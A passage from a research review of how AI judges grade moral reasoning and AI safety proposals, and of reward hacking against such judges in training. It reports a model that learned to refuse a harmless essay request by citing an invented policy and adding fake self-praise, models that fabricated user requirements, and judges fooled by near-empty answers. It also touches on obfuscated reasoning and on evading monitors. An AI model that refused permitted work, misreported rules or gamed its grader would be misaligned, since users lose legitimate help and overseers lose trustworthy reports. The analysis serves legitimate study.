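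Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. Even in 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, they found 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made. Many of the models' extra points would suit almost any dilemma. For example, 816 required the reasoning to connect to the conclusion, and 597 required a balanced framing. The philosophers' extra points were more often about particular consequences, such as effects on someone's career or on public institutions.

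The wording of the criteria may also lower scores. Across the 5,181 matched pairs of human and model criteria from the first section, the judge marked the human version as met 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. The human versions were often stricter. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, the philosopher's criterion requires a response that "honestly assesses" whether a small room would be suitable and humane, while the model's requires only that the response consider the dog's welfare and whether the environment is suitable.

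GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human-written criteria in the public half of MoReBench against the benchmark's rule that a criterion should fit most good responses. It proposed rewrites for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the rewrites. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

These results are good evidence that a low MoReBench score doesn't prove poor moral reasoning, since a philosopher may require a particular point that a good answer leaves out. The results are weaker evidence that the reasoning is good, because a more general criterion is also easier to satisfy with general language. For example, one original criterion required the response to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist without a clear way forward. The rewritten version requires the response to address the practical implications of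 declining medication, including for future treatment, and a sentence that merely mentions those implications might be enough.

The rewritten criteria also separate models less well. The gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. Alternatively, the criteria may have become too easy. A researcher could check by writing answers that name every relevant topic but contain no argument, and scoring them with both sets of criteria. If the rewrites raised the scores of these empty answers as much as those of real ones, the 18-point gain would be weak evidence about reasoning.

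Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that rubrics of this kind can't test whether an argument is logically valid. They also say they can't tell whether 60% is a poor result or one that humans would get too, because they have no human comparison on the same task. The experts' arguments in MoReBench's own test offer only a partial comparison, since they cover 30 dilemmas and had to be about 500 words long.

### Finding the facts that matter

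Both sides of this dispute use dilemmas that lay out the relevant facts for the model. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that this spares the model much of the task of working out what is morally relevant. A typical test scenario leaves out irrelevant detail and uses verbs such as "steal" or "lie", which signal what is at stake. A model could pick out the moral issues by responding to those words.

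Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 12 scenarios and six models. They asked the models and members of the public to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these comparisons into scores relative to the public's answers.

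The first experiment used published scenarios. None of the six models did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four beat the public at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest lead there, at 0.33, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. For the second experiment, the researchers used unpublished scenarios, removed morally loaded language and placed the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying those features, and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.14 above the public to 0.35 below it, which corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons.

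The reversal fits the idea that the models had relied on loaded words, but the new scenarios also differed in other ways. They contained more irrelevant detail, and the models could not have seen them in training. Measuring the effect of the loaded words would require an experiment that changed only those words. These models are also much weaker than current ones, so the gap may now be a different size.

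The graders here were people, and their judgments also have limits. Professional philosophers' answers did no better than the public's on any of the five tasks. The philosophers may have had no advantage on everyday dilemmas, or the raters may not have recognised it. On average, 73% of raters agreed with the majority about which answer was better, but eight people choosing at random would reach about 64%. Kilov and colleagues also warn that differences in style may have influenced the raters, and suggest having models rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the models', before comparing them.

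## Judging AI safety research proposals

Unlike a moral argument, which is complete when a judge reads it, a research proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, so a judge has to guess how the experiments will turn out and whether the results will matter. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether models make these guesses the way experienced AI safety researchers do.

### How the proposals were written and rated

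Researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written 93 proposals for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it, and the team discarded poor questions and added some of its own. Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 new proposals per question. In later rounds, it graded the drafts, helped to pick three per question and rewrote each in 200 to 250 words. That left 135 proposals for 45 questions.

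One question is how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for, in case a deployed model tries to get around its safeguards. One proposal is to test whether such a model would attack more successfully if it could observe side effects of the monitoring software, such as delays. The experiment would compare a model that knows only the monitoring rules with one that has also read transcripts of its own earlier runs.

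Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, first scoring them alone, then discussing them with a partner and revising their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

On the rating scale, 1 meant a typical idea from a language model and 5 meant an idea worthy of a mentor in the fellowship. Since a model had written every proposal, raters using this scale might have been tempted to mark down those that sounded most like a machine. Their instructions were to focus on the concepts and not "just pick out LLM sounding text", but nobody tested whether this worked.

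### Experts who barely agreed

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 53% before discussion, barely above chance, and 49% after it. Strong-confidence preferences did slightly better before discussion, at 59%, and clearly better after it, at 68%. Among strong-confidence preferences after discussion, agreement rose to 83% when the two scores differed by at least two points, though on fewer than 20 comparisons.

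A model sorted 129 recorded disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability (how feasible the project is) and novelty. In 9%, one of them did not know the relevant earlier work. In 17%, somebody had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. Wording therefore affected the experts too, and they might score the same idea differently if the proposal were written more clearly.

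For the benchmark, the researchers kept only pairs of proposals that one rater had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 pairs and different questions in the other 74. One researcher's preferences determine the correct answer for 38 of the 92 pairs.

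The 77% estimate of expert accuracy is indirect. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew a score for each from the raters in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement. The estimate falls to about 70% in the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four most frequent proposals.

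### Scores close to chance

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, choosing the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Grok 4.5 scored 58%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

With only 92 pairs, these scores can't rank the models. The standard deviation of a score that comes from pure guessing is:

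√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points

The 19 scores average 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, which is about the spread that guessing would produce. The best of 19 independent guessers would score nearly 60% on average.

There is some evidence in Fable 5's favour besides its rank. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. When it scored one proposal at a time, its accuracy also rose with effort, from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both tests. On the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62%, only eight points below the experts.

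Newer models have not clearly done better. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the 19, came out in October 2025 and scored 56%. Kimi K3 and Opus 5, the two newest, came out in July 2026 and scored 59% and 51%. On 92 pairs, a score between about 40% and 50% could plausibly come from guessing, so it need not mean that a model's taste is the reverse of the experts'.

The comparison also gives the experts an advantage, because they discussed the proposals with a partner before settling on the scores behind the 77% figure, while each model answered alone. The experts' solo agreement of 53% isn't a fair substitute, because it covers all the proposals they compared, including many that were hard to separate. We don't know how well a researcher working alone would do on these 92 pairs.

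### The order of the proposals and the question they answer

Some models judged the same two proposals differently when their order was reversed. Baig and colleagues asked each model for the probability that the first proposal was the preferred one, then swapped the proposals and asked again. Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities moved by 25 points on average, but they moved by 16 points when the question was repeated in the same order, so much of that instability was noise. Fable 5's moved by about 4 points in both cases.

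Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though the benchmark averages over both orders. This is weak evidence, because there are only 19 models and their accuracy scores are so noisy. The measure of order sensitivity also doesn't include direction, so it can't be used to tell whether a model preferred the proposal that came first.

More surprisingly, the models also seem to have judged how well each proposal answered the question at the top of the page. This was an error because, according to the rubric they were given, every proposal answers its question well enough and raters should judge the idea itself. When both proposals addressed the same question, a classifier found that 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

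Justifications can misreport the real reason for a choice, so it helps that the researchers also removed the question and asked again. These are the accuracies of the five models behind their main estimate:

| Model | Same question (18 pairs), shown | Same question, hidden | Different questions (74 pairs), shown | Different questions, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 31% | 47% | 69% | 61% |
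| Kimi K3 | 33% | 53% | 66% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 33% | 44% | 59% | 61% |
| Opus 5 | 22% | 39% | 52% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Average | 29.4% | 46.6% | 59.0% | 59.0% |

Hiding the question raised the judges' average accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. The judges had relied too much on context, the opposite of the fault in the inference classifiers and reward models that ignored it.

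However, the gain only brought them up to chance. Removing the question removed a source of wrong answers but didn't make the models share the experts' preferences. The 17-point gain is also only about three of the 18 pairs per model, and all five models saw the same pairs. Of all 19 models, 16 improved, one stayed the same and two got worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 67% to 50%, and Opus 4.5 from 50% to 47%.

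A summary of one discussion suggests why answering the question well would count against a proposal. One researcher disliked a proposal for "just executing the prompt", meaning that it did the obvious next thing and lacked novelty, while their discussion partner valued it as a simple first step. If other experts often reacted like the first researcher, a judge that rewarded a close fit to the question would tend to pick the less original idea.

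A proposal can also seem to fit a question closely because it repeats the question's terms, much as models trained on MultiNLI treated shared words as a sign of entailment. TASTE doesn't measure this overlap, so the models judging the proposals may have responded to the question's meaning, its wording or both.

### Novelty the models noticed but did not use

An appendix on "novelty bias" looks for qualities that might explain the models' choices. Baig and colleagues had five models say which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was newer relative to the existing literature. They then correlated these ratings with the model's own preferences and with the experts'. The averages and ranges below come from the values in their chart:

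| Quality, as the model rated it | Correlation with the model's own preference | Correlation with the experts' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.72 (0.56 to 0.83) | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Tractability | −0.36 (−0.44 to −0.28) | −0.38 (−0.42 to −0.29) |
| Novelty | −0.02 (−0.22 to 0.12) | 0.40 (0.36 to 0.51) |

The models' overall preferences had almost nothing to do with their own novelty ratings, though the heading could suggest that they favour new ideas too much. Those ratings matched the experts' preferences better than the models' importance ratings did. They apparently captured something the experts valued that the models' overall preferences didn't reflect.

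Models and experts both tended to prefer projects that the models considered less tractable, meaning harder to finish. The paper's text gives both correlations as roughly −0.2, weaker than any value in the chart. With either set of values, tractability doesn't explain why the models and experts disagreed.

Importance is where the models' judgment is most likely to have gone wrong. They preferred the proposals they rated as important, but the experts mostly disagreed about which proposals were important. A model might rate a proposal as important because the text mentions deception or catastrophic risk, in which case vocabulary would be part of the problem. It might equally do so because it overestimates what the experiment can show. The correlation of 0.72 may also arise because a model that already favors a proposal rates it highly on any quality.

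These correlations all come from the same 92 pairs, and some proposals appear in more than one pair. Even if the pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.55. The appendix doesn't establish that asking a judge about novelty separately would improve its choices, but this would be worth testing on new proposals.

### What the scores leave open about wording

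TASTE never reworded a proposal while keeping its idea, so models' low scores on it are not evidence that they prefer jargon. A judge could score 50% by picking whichever proposal had more technical terms, by ignoring the terms but judging experiments poorly, or by choosing at random.

The proposals as they stand would also be a poor test for such a preference. The instructions Opus 4.6 used to generate them prohibited buzzwords and five words that might give away a machine author: "systematic", "taxonomy", "characterization", "novelty" and "suite". Later instructions called for research questions worded as in a conversation between colleagues. The field's terms were still allowed, and the example about monitoring software refers to "red teams" and "resampling". But one model wrote every proposal to one format and length, which must have reduced the differences in style. A judge that strongly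 preferred jargon would have had less to act on than in ordinary use.

Selection may also have made the task unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 had already graded the drafts, so experts saw few of the proposals it rated plainly weak. The remaining proposals differed in ways that had not led it to reject them. Opus 4.6 scored 45% on the benchmark, and other models that rate proposals similarly may have had the same disadvantage. Models could be more accurate on an unfiltered set of good and bad proposals.

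Worked examples show how a judge could come to rely on particular terms. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' scores and comments, Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models often justified their judgments with simple rules about which techniques a given researcher liked. In one case, the justification was that a researcher tended to mark down studies that relied heavily on synthetic data. The name of a technique is part of a proposal's substance, but a judge that scores the name without assessing whether the technique suits the problem is using a shortcut.

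Baig and colleagues also collected a separate set of ratings in which they tried to match the style of competing proposals. Researchers compared paraphrased human proposals with machine-written ones of about the same length, and each kind won about half the time. This doesn't show that the ideas were equally good, because the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time. They had no discussion stage and gave no confidence ratings. The team adds that matching the style restricted the kinds of ideas that would fit. Controlling for style can therefore change the substance, just as removing jargon can.

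Accuracy would be a poor measure for a rewording test on TASTE's proposals, because most models are already near chance and their accuracy can't fall much. Researchers could instead reword each proposal as in the earlier audit and record how far a model's stated probability moves towards the technical version. Fable 5 would suit this test because its probabilities move by only about 4 points when given the same pair again.

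### Rating arguments instead of proposals

Raters for Cooper and colleagues' dataset make a narrower judgment than TASTE requires. They rate how far a critique damages a position, without having to decide whether the position is true or predict an experiment's result. Their rubric includes a good deal of guidance on how much wording should count.

Each critique gets seven scores from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims being attacked, and strength is how well the critique refutes them. The others are correctness, clarity, focus on a single issue, "dead weight" and an overall rating. The overall rating starts from centrality multiplied by strength. Insight and good writing might then raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while one with a perfect refutation but a lot of waffle and errors might get only 0.5.

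The rubric also separates qualities that a careless judge might confuse. Saying "X is wrong" instead of "X may not hold" doesn't make a critique stronger if the reasons are the same, and neither does appealing to what most philosophers think. A text counts as clear if a reader can work out exactly what it means with some effort, so a dense but rigorous proof can score 1 for clarity. Precise technical language should therefore neither raise nor lower the score.

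Dead weight is the closest of the seven to surface vocabulary. It covers text that seems meaningful but conveys nothing, such as a complaint that a position leaves out "nuanced complexities" without naming any. It also covers irrelevant additions. Suppose the position is that deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, is plausible. A critic gives a reason to doubt this, then adds that the real problems with AI are bias and poor generalisation. Those concerns are genuine, but the addition is usually dead weight because it has no bearing on the position.

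The dataset's main scores would barely register a judge's failure to notice such text. One of the two scoring methods compares only overall ratings. The other combines the errors on all the items, where e is the absolute difference between the model's rating and the expert's:

loss = 0.5 e_overall + 0.2 e_centrality×strength + 0.1 e_clarity + 0.1 e_correctness + 0.05 e_dead weight + 0.05 e_single issue

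This version applies when the expert rates clarity at 0.5 or higher. If half of a critique is dead weight and a judge finds none, the mistake adds 0.025 to the loss, unless the dead weight also affects the judge's other ratings. For comparison, GPT-5, the best model in the original tests, had an average loss of 0.211. Reporting dead-weight errors separately would reveal more about the effect of vocabulary than either combined score.

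The experts agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Six raters also tested their agreement on a set of 52 critiques, though two rated only part of it. After seven to eight hours of meetings, they reduced all but three of their large disagreements to 0.3 or less. One of the remaining three concerned a proposal to force ethnic mixing in housing. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and its overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken that objection into account.

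Judging a finished argument may be easier than judging a plan. But the raters in this project also worked together on a detailed rubric, and Cooper rated nearly every critique, so their agreement may partly reflect shared habits. They did not see where a critique came from, though they could often tell when a model had written it.

The raters also had trouble with vague wording. Some critiques, especially those written by models, hinted at a good objection without quite making it, and the raters had to decide how much credit to give. A reader who knows the field can fill in the missing argument and then credit the text for it. Cooper and colleagues suggest choosing positions that need longer, fully spelled-out critiques, which make it harder to read a sophisticated argument into empty prose.

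The Conceptual Reasoning Index adds two tests in which a model doesn't grade prose, each with a weight of 20%. One checks the model's own answers for inconsistencies, such as giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other consists of multiple-choice questions in decision theory. A preference for jargon in other people's writing would have little opportunity to affect either score. The remaining 60% comes from ratings of critiques, and the index's announcement reports no results for style, length or terminology in that part.

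Opus 5 leads the index but scored only 51% on TASTE. With the margin of error, that score could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%, so TASTE may be too small to detect Opus 5's ability. Another possible explanation is that judging arguments and judging proposals are different skills. For now, a high score on the index is not a good reason to trust a model to choose between research projects.

The most relevant evidence on how wording affects ratings of these critiques is still the rewriting experiment from the first section, in which paraphrasing hardly changed a fine-tuned judge's ratings. It tested rewriting in general, not the addition of technical terms. The rubric allows a more specific test without new expert scores. A researcher could take critiques with known ratings and add a sentence such as "This neglects the complex dynamics of deceptive alignment under distributional shift." If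 the sentence adds no argument and doesn't change the meaning of the rest, centrality multiplied by strength should stay the same, dead weight should rise, and the overall rating should stay the same or fall slightly. If a judge raised the overall rating, the added vocabulary would be the reason.

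## Training a model to please the grader

Repeated selection can turn a grader's slight preference into a large change in how a model writes. Developers use graders to choose among many versions of an answer, and then train the model to write more like the chosen ones. Even if an audit finds that technical terms add only a tenth of a point to a critique's rating, this process could make the model use them much more often.

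### How selection enlarges a small preference

The simplest kind of selection is *best-of-N sampling*. A model writes N answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the grader's score is:

score = s + λv

Here s is the answer's substance, v is how much of the favoured vocabulary it contains, and λ is the number of points the grader adds for each unit of vocabulary. Both s and v are distances from the model's average answer. Assume that they are independent and follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_s and σ_v. The score is then normal too, with this standard deviation:

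σ_score = √(σ_s² + λ²σ_v²)

The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer's score averages 1.77 × σ_score. When two independent normal quantities add up to a high total, each contributes on average in proportion to its share of the variance. The expected substance of an answer with a known score is therefore:

E[s | score] = score × σ_s² / σ_score²

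The vocabulary term λv contributes the remaining share, λ²σ_v² / σ_score². Putting in the winner's average score, and dividing the vocabulary term by λ, gives the two gains:

gain in s = 1.77 × σ_s² / σ_score

gain in v = 1.77 × λσ_v² / σ_score

With λ = 0.5 and σ_s = 1, the results depend heavily on how much the vocabulary varies:

| | σ_v = 1 | σ_v = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 1.12 | 1.80 |
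| Gain in substance | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Gain in vocabulary | 0.79 | 4.4 |
| Vocabulary's share of the gain in score | 20% | 69% |

A grader that ignored vocabulary would have raised substance by 1.77. The preference for certain words reduces that gain by about a tenth when vocabulary and substance vary equally, and by almost half when vocabulary varies three times as much.

The grader is the same in both columns, but a different model writes the answers in each. The second column is probably more realistic, because a model can change its words more easily than it can produce a much better argument. For example, it can use "robust" once in one answer and six times in the next. An auditor therefore can't predict what will happen in training from λ alone, and would also need to know how much the wording varies across the model's answers to the same prompt.

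Choosing from more answers makes both gains larger. The best of 1,000 answers scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so with σ_v = 3, substance would rise by 1.8 and vocabulary by 8.1. Reinforcement learning works differently from best-of-N sampling, but it also makes high-scoring answers more likely, over hundreds of steps that each start from the model the previous step produced.

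### What the formula leaves out

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms behind it. The formula covers only the regressional kind, in which the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger, which makes it harder to anticipate.

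In the formula, substance rises for every value of λ, though more slowly than it could. In real training, it can also fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality and trained models against smaller reward models that imitated it. The gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising.

One possible reason is that substance and vocabulary may not be independent. If ρ is the correlation between them, the gain in substance becomes:

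gain in s = 1.77 × (σ_s² + λρσ_sσ_v) / √(σ_s² + λ²σ_v² + 2λρσ_sσ_v)

With σ_v = 3 and a correlation of 0.5, substance would rise by 1.42 instead of 0.98, because answers with more technical terms would also tend to be better argued. With a correlation of −0.8, it would fall by 0.38. A negative correlation could arise if answers have a length limit and stock phrases take up the space that an argument needs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that, for normal distributions, optimising the measure also improves the goal whenever the goal varies more than the error, whatever their correlation. The error here is λv, and its standard deviation is 0.5 in the first column of the table and 1.5 in the second, so the guarantee holds only in the first.

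The normal distribution is a simplification. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that they departed from it, particularly in the tails. Best-of-N sampling draws its winners from the upper tail, so errors in the assumption matter most there. In the same experiments, more preference data seemed to help, but slowly. The best gold score that selection could reach grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that square root by only about 40%.

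The formula also takes λ as given. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the jargon version slightly less than half of the time, so the average λ for those graders may be close to zero, in which case selection would probably not increase jargon. The value of λ can also vary. A grader might reward a few technical terms but penalise a text that is full of them. Training might also lead a model to a kind of answer that it almost never wrote before and that the grader scores far too high.

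### Near-empty answers that earned credit

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a case when a training run went wrong. They were training a model on questions with known answers, and an AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B, decided whether each response matched the reference answer. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only phrases that would introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

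The researchers then gave ten near-empty responses of this kind, some of them only punctuation, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 81%, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%. The phrases are an extreme case of surface vocabulary, since they use the language of reasoning but contain no reasoning. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though, because judges also accepted punctuation such as a colon, which contains no words that could be mistaken for expertise.

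Asking a judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably help. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate fell from 67% to 51%, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, worked better. This reduced the larger judge's error rate from 88% to zero on school mathematics problems, but only from 62% to 50% on more general reasoning questions.

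Retraining the judge brought its average error close to zero. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded responses and added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted 0.1% of the near-empty responses on average, and its agreement with human graders was as good as GPT-4o's. Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, since a judge trained from the same starting model on those alone accepted only 1.1%. The added examples mattered more in the worst case, where they reduced the error from 11.5% to 2.9%.

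Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found in *AdvJudge-Zero* that newer judges, including Qwen3 models, still credited near-empty answers. On a mathematics dataset, five of ten training runs collapsed with one of these judges, and none of ten collapsed after they retrained it.

These tasks had reference answers, which should make grading easier. Alignment reasoning usually has none, so a judge has less to compare an empty response with. People would notice if a model answered moral dilemmas with only a colon, but they could take much longer to notice one that wrote fluent paragraphs of safety language with equally little content.

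### Reasoning judges in training

Judges that reason before scoring seem to do better on fixed tests. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning on and off. Reasoning made the judges about 10 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench. When the researchers padded the worse response with extra words, the largest judge's consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without. Safety was an exception, where a detailed rubric raised that judge's accuracy from 84% to 95%, while reasoning raised it only to 88%.

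Judging is harder during training, because the model being graded keeps changing in whatever direction earns more points. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a strong open model, as the standard of quality. It rated responses to a broad mix of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of these ratings to train smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it.

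They trained two kinds of judge. An ordinary judge learned to output a score directly. A reasoning judge first learned to reproduce the stronger judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for getting close to the right score. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

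The models trained on ordinary judges showed the same rise and fall as in the 2022 experiments. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b declined. Neither larger judges nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the decline, though larger judges delayed it. For models trained on the main reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

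The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, did not predict these outcomes:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Trained models' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14B | 0.88 | Fell after a peak |
| Ordinary, 14B, with rubrics | 0.90 | Similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 0.89 | Kept rising |
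| Reasoning, 8B, without copied reasoning | 0.86 | Similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied from brief reasoning | 0.80 | More reward hacking than with longer reasoning |

The judge with the highest agreement was an ordinary one using rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request, and models still learned to exploit it. So although a content-only rubric made a safety judge steadier on fixed replies, a good rubric may not be enough once a model is trained against the judge.

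### What the trained models had learned to write

Liu and colleagues read the output of a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to raise its scores by refusing requests and justifying the refusals, rather than by giving better answers. Asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to succeed, it replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays and offered to help with something else. It then added text made to look like the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples and found the same strategy in all of them.

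Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a model that learned to imitate alignment reasoning because a grader rewarded it. The output looks like a well-explained refusal, with a rule, its application to the request, and an offer of an alternative. But the rule doesn't exist, and the request was harmless. The judge's instructions covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness and accuracy, which may be why a refusal could score well.

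Vocabulary was only part of the trick. The invented policy is a false claim, and the fake ending and self-praise could lead a judge to mistake part of the response for someone else's evaluation. Scoring the response as these elements are removed one at a time would show how much the language of policy and refusal contributes without them. A version that stated the false policy in casual words would be especially useful.

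The strategy also fooled a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues studied, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This ranked the Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored much lower, 39%, on the section of difficult requests. The two Qwen models trained in the same way did much worse, so the result partly depended on the starting model.

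A Llama model trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers scored 91% and 86% on the two sections, about level with OpenAI's o3. Its answers presented extra requirements as if the user had set them, and then met those requirements. GPT-4.1 tended to accept these requirements as real and mark down the other answer for ignoring them.

Liu and colleagues included a rule against manipulative output in the judge's instructions from the start. They later rewrote the instructions to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. A developer who relied on the stronger judge and the public benchmark would have concluded that training had gone very well, although reading a few of the answers was enough to see that it had not.

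The reasoning judges may have avoided the usual decline partly because they had copied gpt-oss-120b's way of judging, including its mistakes. A model that learned to exploit these judges would then exploit gpt-oss-120b too. Reasoning judges trained without copied reasoning failed, which fits this explanation. But copying can't fully explain the result, since GPT-4.1 made similar mistakes.

### A judge that holds the safety policy

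OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in the first section, uses the same judge, which is given the policy, for fine-tuning and then for reinforcement learning. To produce the fine-tuning examples, OpenAI gives a model trained without any safety data the relevant policy text along with each prompt. After the judge picks the best examples, OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it.

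The judge does not see the same text in both stages:

| Stage | Safety policy | User's prompt | Model's reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing examples for fine-tuning | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Reinforcement learning | Shown | Shown | Hidden | Shown |

OpenAI hides the reasoning from the grader in the second stage because a model penalized for bad thoughts may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Developers read a model's reasoning to check for harmful intent, and this works only if the model has no incentive to disguise its reasoning.

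Hiding the reasoning from the judge also limits the reward for vocabulary. If the judge scored the reasoning and gave higher scores to phrases from the policy, reinforcement learning would fill the reasoning with those phrases whether or not they affected the answer. When the reasoning is hidden, a phrase in it can raise the score only by leading to a better answer, as scored by the judge. The judge still sees the answer, so a model could learn to explain its refusals in whatever words score best.

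The fine-tuning stage does put some pressure on the reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn makes this point in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, which describes using the method against scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. Reinforcement learning there rewarded only the model's actions, to avoid teaching it to trick a grader of its reasoning, but fine-tuning still taught it to imitate chosen examples of reasoning. Choosing examples is a form of selection, so the formula applies. If a judge scored reasoning slightly higher for quoting the policy, too many of the chosen examples would quote it, and the model would learn to do the same.

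A judge that has the platform's policy can check whether a cited rule exists and covers the request, which should make some tricks harder. The judges in the study by Liu and colleagues had no policy to consult, so they couldn't look up the rule that the Llama model had invented. OpenAI reports that its o1 model did better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. This is evidence that the training did not simply teach o1 to refuse more often. It doesn't show whether the judge was scoring the substance of o1's explanations, because the tests measured whether the model complied.

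A study with open models suggests that a model can learn the form of safety reasoning without reliably acting on it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller models on examples written by larger reasoning models. A guard model, Llama-3-Guard-8B, filtered the examples and gave the reward in reinforcement learning. The smaller models learned the pattern of reasoning about safety but still gave some harmful answers, many of them accompanied by the kind of reasoning they had been taught.

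For a large share of the prompts on which a model gave a harmful answer, more than half of its answers were safe when Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight. The harmful answers also left the model's internal state closer to that of the original model, before safety training. They therefore kept the one of the eight answers whose internal state had moved furthest from the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three safety tests, but it also lowered scores on two general tests by about 8% and 11%.

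This method compares internal states rather than words, so sounding responsible doesn't directly raise an answer's score. But the researchers used it only to choose among finished answers. If developers trained a model to increase the distance itself, the model might learn to do that without becoming safer.

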